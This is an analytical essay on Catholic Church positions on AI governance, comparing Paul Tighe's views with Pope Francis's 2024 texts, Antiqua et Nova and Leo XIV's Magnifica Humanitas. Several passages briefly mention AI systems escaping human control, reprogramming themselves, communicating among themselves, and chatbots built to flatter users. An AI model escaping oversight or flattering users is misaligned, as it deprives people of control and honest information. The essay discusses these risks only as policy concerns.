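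Tighe is even vaguer about enforcement. He has proposed no inspectors, licences or penalties, though an international rule needs someone to check whether companies and governments comply, and consequences for those that don't.

He has also proposed no limits on frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. The risk-based approach he praised starts from particular uses, such as ranking CVs, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its makers may not know all of them when they release it. To address the dangers he named in March, including biological weapons and systems that escape human control, a government might want to test models before release or restrict who can train them. Tighe has not said whether he would support either measure.

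### Objections to the Church's role

It is fair to question the Catholic Church's standing to advise anyone on governance, because for decades its leaders failed to stop priests from abusing children, and many of them protected the institution first. Robert Hurley, who researches trust in organisations, takes up this objection in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026), written in response to Leo's encyclical. He recalls that John Paul II issued his first formal communication on the abuse in 1993, eight years after experts had identified it as widespread, and devoted a whole paragraph of it to condemning sensationalism in the media. The reckoning came only in 2002, after a Boston Globe investigation.

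Hurley replies that this history gives the Church something to teach. He argues that organisations, including churches, banks and AI companies, drift away from their values without noticing and cannot correct themselves without outside scrutiny. He credits Leo with understanding this and with thanking journalists for their help. Hurley's reply is a persuasive argument for independent regulators. It also raises a doubt about Tighe's own method, because Hurley lists secrecy among the things that kept the Church from learning, and the Minerva Dialogues are held in private.

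Another complaint is that the Church offers moral guidance and no policy. Hurley defends this too, arguing that people must learn before they prescribe in a period of great change, so Leo was right to call for continuing dialogue instead of specific rules. Tighe takes much the same approach. But the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act (United Nations, 2026). The Church could remain modest about technical detail and still say, for example, that someone other than the manufacturer should test a dangerous model.

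The bluntest objection comes from within the Vatican. On 18 May 2026 Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters that if the Church organised a code of ethics, profit-driven technology giants "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". He asked who had ever abided by the world's many charters of human rights, USCCB reported. That question applies directly to the model Tighe had recommended. Staglianò's academy works independently but under the umbrella of Tighe's dicastery.

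Staglianò's remedy is to change the human heart. Tighe hopes to align incentives, which is less demanding because a company can respond to a fine without becoming good. The charters are also of some use even when governments break them, because they let victims name the breach, and Europeans can take their complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. That court exists because states agreed to create it and accept its judgments. Tighe's list of prohibitions would need similar backing from states.

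He told The Irish Times in May 2026 that the Church can tell humanity what it should aspire to, but "we can't on our own bring that about". He saw the encyclical as encouragement for people already working for such a future. This is an honest account of what the Church can do, and it answers anyone who accuses the Church of wanting to run AI policy, but it leaves open what that policy should be.

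### The UN and the Vatican's commission in 2026

Governments have begun to build the kind of forum Tighe wanted, though one without much power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and will publish a full one in 2027. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027.

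The Dialogue produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, and Tighe thinks the rivalry between great powers is most intense in the military sphere. But attendance on this scale suggests that states are less divided than he feared in 2021, at least about whether to talk.

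The Holy See supported both efforts through its diplomats. In New York on 19 June, its delegation welcomed the panel's work and spoke of a widening gap between fast technology and slow rules, according to the Holy See Mission (2026). At the Dialogue, according to de Carvalho (2026) in *Holy See*, Archbishop Balestrero called for human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes and for a chain of accountability from developers to users. He also warned about technology concentrated in a few powerful corporations. Two days later the delegation of Vatican City State, the territory the pope governs, asked for solid legal frameworks with independent oversight and said prudence might require countries to adopt AI more slowly. That statement, in Vatican City State's *The WSIS Forum 2026 Ministerial Roundtable in Geneva* (2026), is more specific than Tighe has been.

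Tighe has no known role on the UN panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity, and he did not deliver the Holy See's statement at the Dialogue. But he was in Geneva that week, and on 8 July he spoke about the encyclical at the AI for Good summit, a separate event run by the International Telecommunication Union. He also explained why the Holy See takes part in the global debate on AI. Vatican City State's *High-Level Conversation in Geneva on the Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes him as a member of the Holy See's new Interdicasterial Commission on AI.

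His only formal position in the events of 2026 is on that commission. Leo approved the commission on 3 May at an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny, then head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Under the terms set out in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), the head of each of the seven member bodies appoints a representative, and that dicastery coordinates the work for a renewable term of one year. The dicastery is meant to help the members collaborate and exchange information, including on how the Holy See itself uses AI.

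The commission first met on 17 June. Its likely first steps were to map existing projects, collect themes from its members and work on guidelines for AI inside the Holy See, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). The commission has no authority over companies or states.

It is slightly unclear who leads the commission now. Sister Alessandra Smerilli succeeded Czerny at the dicastery on 1 September, according to Independent Catholic News' *Pope Leo appoints Sister to lead Dicastery for Integral Human Development*, but Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of 'new forms of slavery' in AI age* still called him the commission's president on 25 November. The founding text mentions no president, only a coordinating dicastery.

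Tighe welcomed the commission in May because "no one dicastery" could deal with AI alone. It gives him part of the coordination he had asked for in 2021. He had hoped the Secretariat of State would lead it, but the Secretariat, which directs the Holy See's diplomats, is not among the commission's seven members. The commission on which Tighe sits therefore does not decide what those diplomats say at the UN.

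## How do his views compare with Pope Francis's 2024 Peace Message and G7 address?

Pope Francis asked governments for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in his speech to G7 leaders in Italy on 14 June that year. Tighe does not appear to have asked for either in his own words. On most other points the two men agree, and Tighe is sometimes more specific.

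### What Francis said

Francis (2023) addressed *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* to heads of state, religious leaders and the general public. He gave thanks for what science has cured, but argued that technology is never neutral, because the people who design and own it bring their own values and interests to it. He wanted bodies that would examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected, because he thought it was not enough to presume that developers would behave well. He expected AI systems to help determine who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and warned that their errors could compound into social inequality.

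Francis used the phrase "technological dictatorship" to warn that people who try to overcome every human limit through technology risk losing control over themselves. Where that ambition prevails, he argued, knowledge and wealth could also end up in a few hands and put democracy at risk. He also saw a serious problem when propagandists spread false news using AI systems that hallucinate.

In his 2024 Peace Message, Francis wrote that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects", because moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms. He concluded there only that humans must keep meaningful oversight of weapons. In the last section, he urged all nations to adopt a binding treaty regulating both the development and the use of AI. International organisations would help nations reach agreements and coordinate their enforcement. He wanted the rules to encourage good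 practice as well as prevent harm, and lawmakers to listen to the poor and the powerless.

Francis read out only part of his G7 speech because of time limits, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, but the full text went into the official record. In that text, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) distinguished between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose among options by applying fixed criteria or statistics, but deciding takes a person's wisdom and practical judgement about what is at stake. He therefore asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use, saying, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

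Francis called the algorithm "neither objective nor neutral" and added that it can examine only what people have put into numbers. His example was a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It might take account of ethnic origin or an old parking fine, and it cannot allow for a person's ability to change. He was less convincing when he said that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and only rearranges what it finds, a description that is now badly outdated. He ended by telling the leaders that everyone must use AI well but that "the onus is on politics" to make this possible. He did not repeat his request for a treaty.

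### Concentrated power

Both men fear that AI will enrich and empower a few people. Francis traces the danger to what he calls the technocratic paradigm, an idea he developed in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. In the Peace Message he described a system that joins the economy to technology, puts efficiency first and tends to ignore whatever doesn't serve its immediate interests. At the G7 he added that AI could strengthen this tendency because it favours what can be counted.

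Tighe uses the same term, but he also describes what powerful people do, such as lobbying. Those descriptions are more useful to a legislator, who can regulate lobbying but can't do much about a mentality. Tighe mentions the imbalance between countries less often than Francis did. Francis told the G7 that the few nations with the best microchips already dominate the use of AI, and that the technology could bring greater injustice between advanced and developing nations.

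Tighe and Francis are closest in their view that technology is not neutral. At the G7, Francis said that technology always includes the worldview of the people who invented and developed it. Tighe made much the same point to Watkins seven months later.

### Weapons

Francis asked for human oversight of autonomous weapons in December 2023 and for a ban in June 2024. The two requests are compatible, since he told the G7 that a ban starts with greater human control. Tighe has criticised military rivalry and the pressure on Anthropic to relax its limits on military uses of its models. These criticisms are consistent with wanting either a ban or only strict supervision.

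Tighe came closest to endorsing Francis's call when he signed *Antiqua et Nova*, in which his dicastery and the doctrinal one repeated it. By signing, he accepted the position as an official of the Holy See, but this doesn't show how he would defend it, for instance against the argument that a machine might hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding is an answer to that argument, because he objects to the machine's choice even when it is accurate.

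### Disinformation and friendly chatbots

In the Peace Message, Francis was concerned that false content can interfere with elections and destroy trust in the media. At the G7, he said that a model treats an idea as more valid the more often the idea appears, so it may legitimise fake news and strengthen a culture that is already dominant. Tighe is more concerned with the business model that rewards companies for spreading such material.

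Francis also anticipated part of Tighe's 2026 argument about flattery. He told the G7 that conversations with chatbots would often be "pleasant and reassuring", because their makers would design them to respond to each user's psychological needs. He thought people's need for companionship could make them forget that the machine is not human. In 2021, Tighe had already expressed a related fear about obliging machines.

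### Courts, treaties and what nations can agree on

Tighe and Francis both want ethics to be considered before a product exists. Francis used the phrase "ethics by design" in the Peace Message, and wanted ethical considerations to apply from the start of research through to marketing. He also wanted the companies that make AI systems, those who deploy them and government authorities to have clear legal responsibilities. Tighe has said less about liability, though he praised the European Union's risk-based approach.

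Tighe and Francis differ over the use of AI in courts. Tighe thought a flawed AI system might still improve on human judges. Francis accepted that prejudice in the data is a problem, but he also objected that a prisoner has free will and may act in ways no one expects, while the program can only compare that prisoner with others. Better data would not resolve this objection. Both men could accept a judge treating the software's estimate as one piece of advice, but Francis feared that in practice the software would make the final decision.

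Tighe was more cautious than Francis about a treaty on AI, at least in 2021, when he doubted that such a fractured world could agree on much more than prohibitions. Two years later, Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI "in its many forms". These positions don't conflict much, because Francis was saying what nations ought to do, while Tighe was guessing what they would do. Francis also told the G7 that it was becoming harder to agree on the major issues of social life, and that a single set of global values might be out of reach. He proposed shared principles instead, which is close to Tighe's argument that people can agree on human rights without sharing a philosophy.

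By March 2026 Tighe wanted the Church to promote global governance of new technologies. To diplomats, "global governance" can mean a treaty, but it can also mean forums, voluntary standards or scientific panels. His support for international rules is therefore not necessarily support for the treaty Francis proposed, though he has said nothing that rules it out.

### Loss of control and financial pressure

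Francis raised the issue of human control over AI at the G7, almost two years before Tighe spoke of "systems escaping human control". Tighe's phrase is blunter, but Francis gave more explanation. He said that neither users nor programmers would fully control the good use of advanced AI, and that programs would probably soon communicate directly with one another to improve their performance. He also acknowledged that programmers themselves find it hard to understand how complex algorithms reach their results.

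Tighe names biological weapons, while Francis wrote more generally in the Peace Message of sophisticated weapons falling into the wrong hands and helping terrorists. Tighe also goes further on money. Francis condemned greed and the thirst for power in the same message, but in 2026 Tighe raised the fear of a financial bubble, which would put pressure even on a company whose managers were not greedy.

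### Did either man influence the other?

Tighe and Francis probably agree on much because both were drawing on *Laudato Si'* and *Fratelli Tutti*. In the Peace Message, Francis cites *Laudato Si'* for his claim that technology is not neutral and *Fratelli Tutti* for his argument about international organisations. Tighe can't have taken his ideas from the Peace Message, because he gave his interview to Green two years before it.

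The Peace Message also draws on speeches Francis gave to two audiences that Tighe helped to bring to Rome. Its list of values for AI, which includes transparency, privacy and reliability, comes from Francis's speech to the Minerva Dialogues in March 2023. He cites the same speech when he asks for bodies to examine the ethics of AI. For his claim that technology which worsens inequality is not true progress, he cites his speech to the Vatican's 2019 conference on the digital age. The footnotes show that these meetings gave Francis occasions to work out his position, but not that he took any of it from Tighe. There is no public evidence that Tighe helped to write either the message or the G7 address.

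### How *Antiqua et Nova* developed the two texts

There is better evidence that Tighe's research network influenced the note that followed, the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), which refers readers to the network's *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* for background. Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025, two weeks before its publication. About a quarter of its 117 numbered paragraphs concern what intelligence is. The two dicasteries that issued it argue that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body and lives among others, while AI only performs functions.

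The passages on power make Francis's worry more specific. The dicasteries write that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI, and that no individual can fully oversee the vast datasets behind them. They say this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, and easier to manipulate AI for private gain or to steer public opinion. They also fear that the large AI companies will keep the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it. In healthcare, they warn of "medicine for the rich", the same danger Tighe raises in his example of better diagnosis.

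In the Vatican note, the dicasteries write that a model may produce a falsehood nobody intended, but they consider it worse when someone makes a deepfake (a false image, video or recording of a person) to cause harm. They ask for careful regulation and also expect anyone who shares such material to check it first.

In the paragraphs on war, the dicasteries quote Francis's G7 appeal and add that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that it must be a last resort, and that they could start an arms race. Some AI researchers fear that the technology could threaten the survival of humanity. The dicasteries say this fear deserves serious attention, but they are more immediately concerned about people who misuse AI on purpose. Tighe has not ranked these dangers in his own name, and he said little about war in his January and February 2025 interviews on the note.

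The note he was presenting also helps to explain his vaguest remark about loss of control, and it states the problem more clearly than he did in his interview. His comment to Watkins about machines that reprogram themselves was close to the note's wording. In the paragraph on accountability, the dicasteries write about systems "capable of learning, correction, and reprogramming" and ask who answers for them. In the next paragraph they address the question he left out, writing that as models learn more independently, people may become less able to keep them serving human purposes.

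Antiqua et Nova does not mention Francis's proposed AI treaty in any of its 117 paragraphs. It says the law should hold companies and other bodies accountable for their use of AI, and regulators should watch for excessive surveillance. Otherwise it relies on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger institutions should leave to smaller ones what those can do for themselves. It lists those who must act, from individual users and families to international organisations. The treaty may be left out only because the note is mainly intended for parents, teachers, priests and bishops, who cannot sign treaties. Tighe therefore endorsed the weapons ban by signing the note, but not the treaty.

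### What Leo XIV kept and added

Francis's successor gave these concerns the higher authority of an encyclical. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution and its effects on workers. The Associated Press summarised the new encyclical as calling for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good before profit.

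On 30 October Leo applied it in a speech to AI researchers. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, the participants included Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which co-organised the meeting. Members of the Vatican's AI commission also took part, but the article does not specify whether Tighe was among them.

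Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, began by quoting the G7 address and called Francis's words about machines and killing more relevant than ever. He repeated the call for a ban and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards it. He also repeated the demand in the encyclical that AI be "disarmed". His warning about reducing people to data differs slightly by language. The Italian text places the person on a list of suspects, which suggests the police, while the English text quoted by Catholic Culture uses "target list", which suggests an army.

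On power, Leo said that AI must not serve only a privileged few, a worry Tighe had expressed in 2021. Leo also quoted the encyclical's teaching that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care and knowledge. None of his five considerations deals with disinformation, so the speech adds nothing on that subject to what Francis and the note had said.

Leo made the position on regulation more specific in two ways. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control, which supports Francis's side of the argument about prisoners. He also rejected rights and legal personhood for AI systems, because a victim might then face "a faceless entity" with no human to answer for the harm. This extends Francis's claim that weapons cannot be morally responsible, because it implies that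 a company should not be able to pass blame to a machine that cannot bear it.

He also told the researchers that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. That is a reason to limit how powerful a model may be, though neither he nor Tighe has set such a limit.

Leo's largest addition concerns institutions. Francis had asked for a treaty and for international organisations to coordinate it. Leo thinks the ethical principles are largely known already. He asked for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability" (in the Associated Press version), so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. Independent oversight and remedies are the parts of enforcement that Tighe has left out. But Leo did not name the institutions,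 and without an agreement among states it is hard to see how they would get the power to inspect a company or compel a government.
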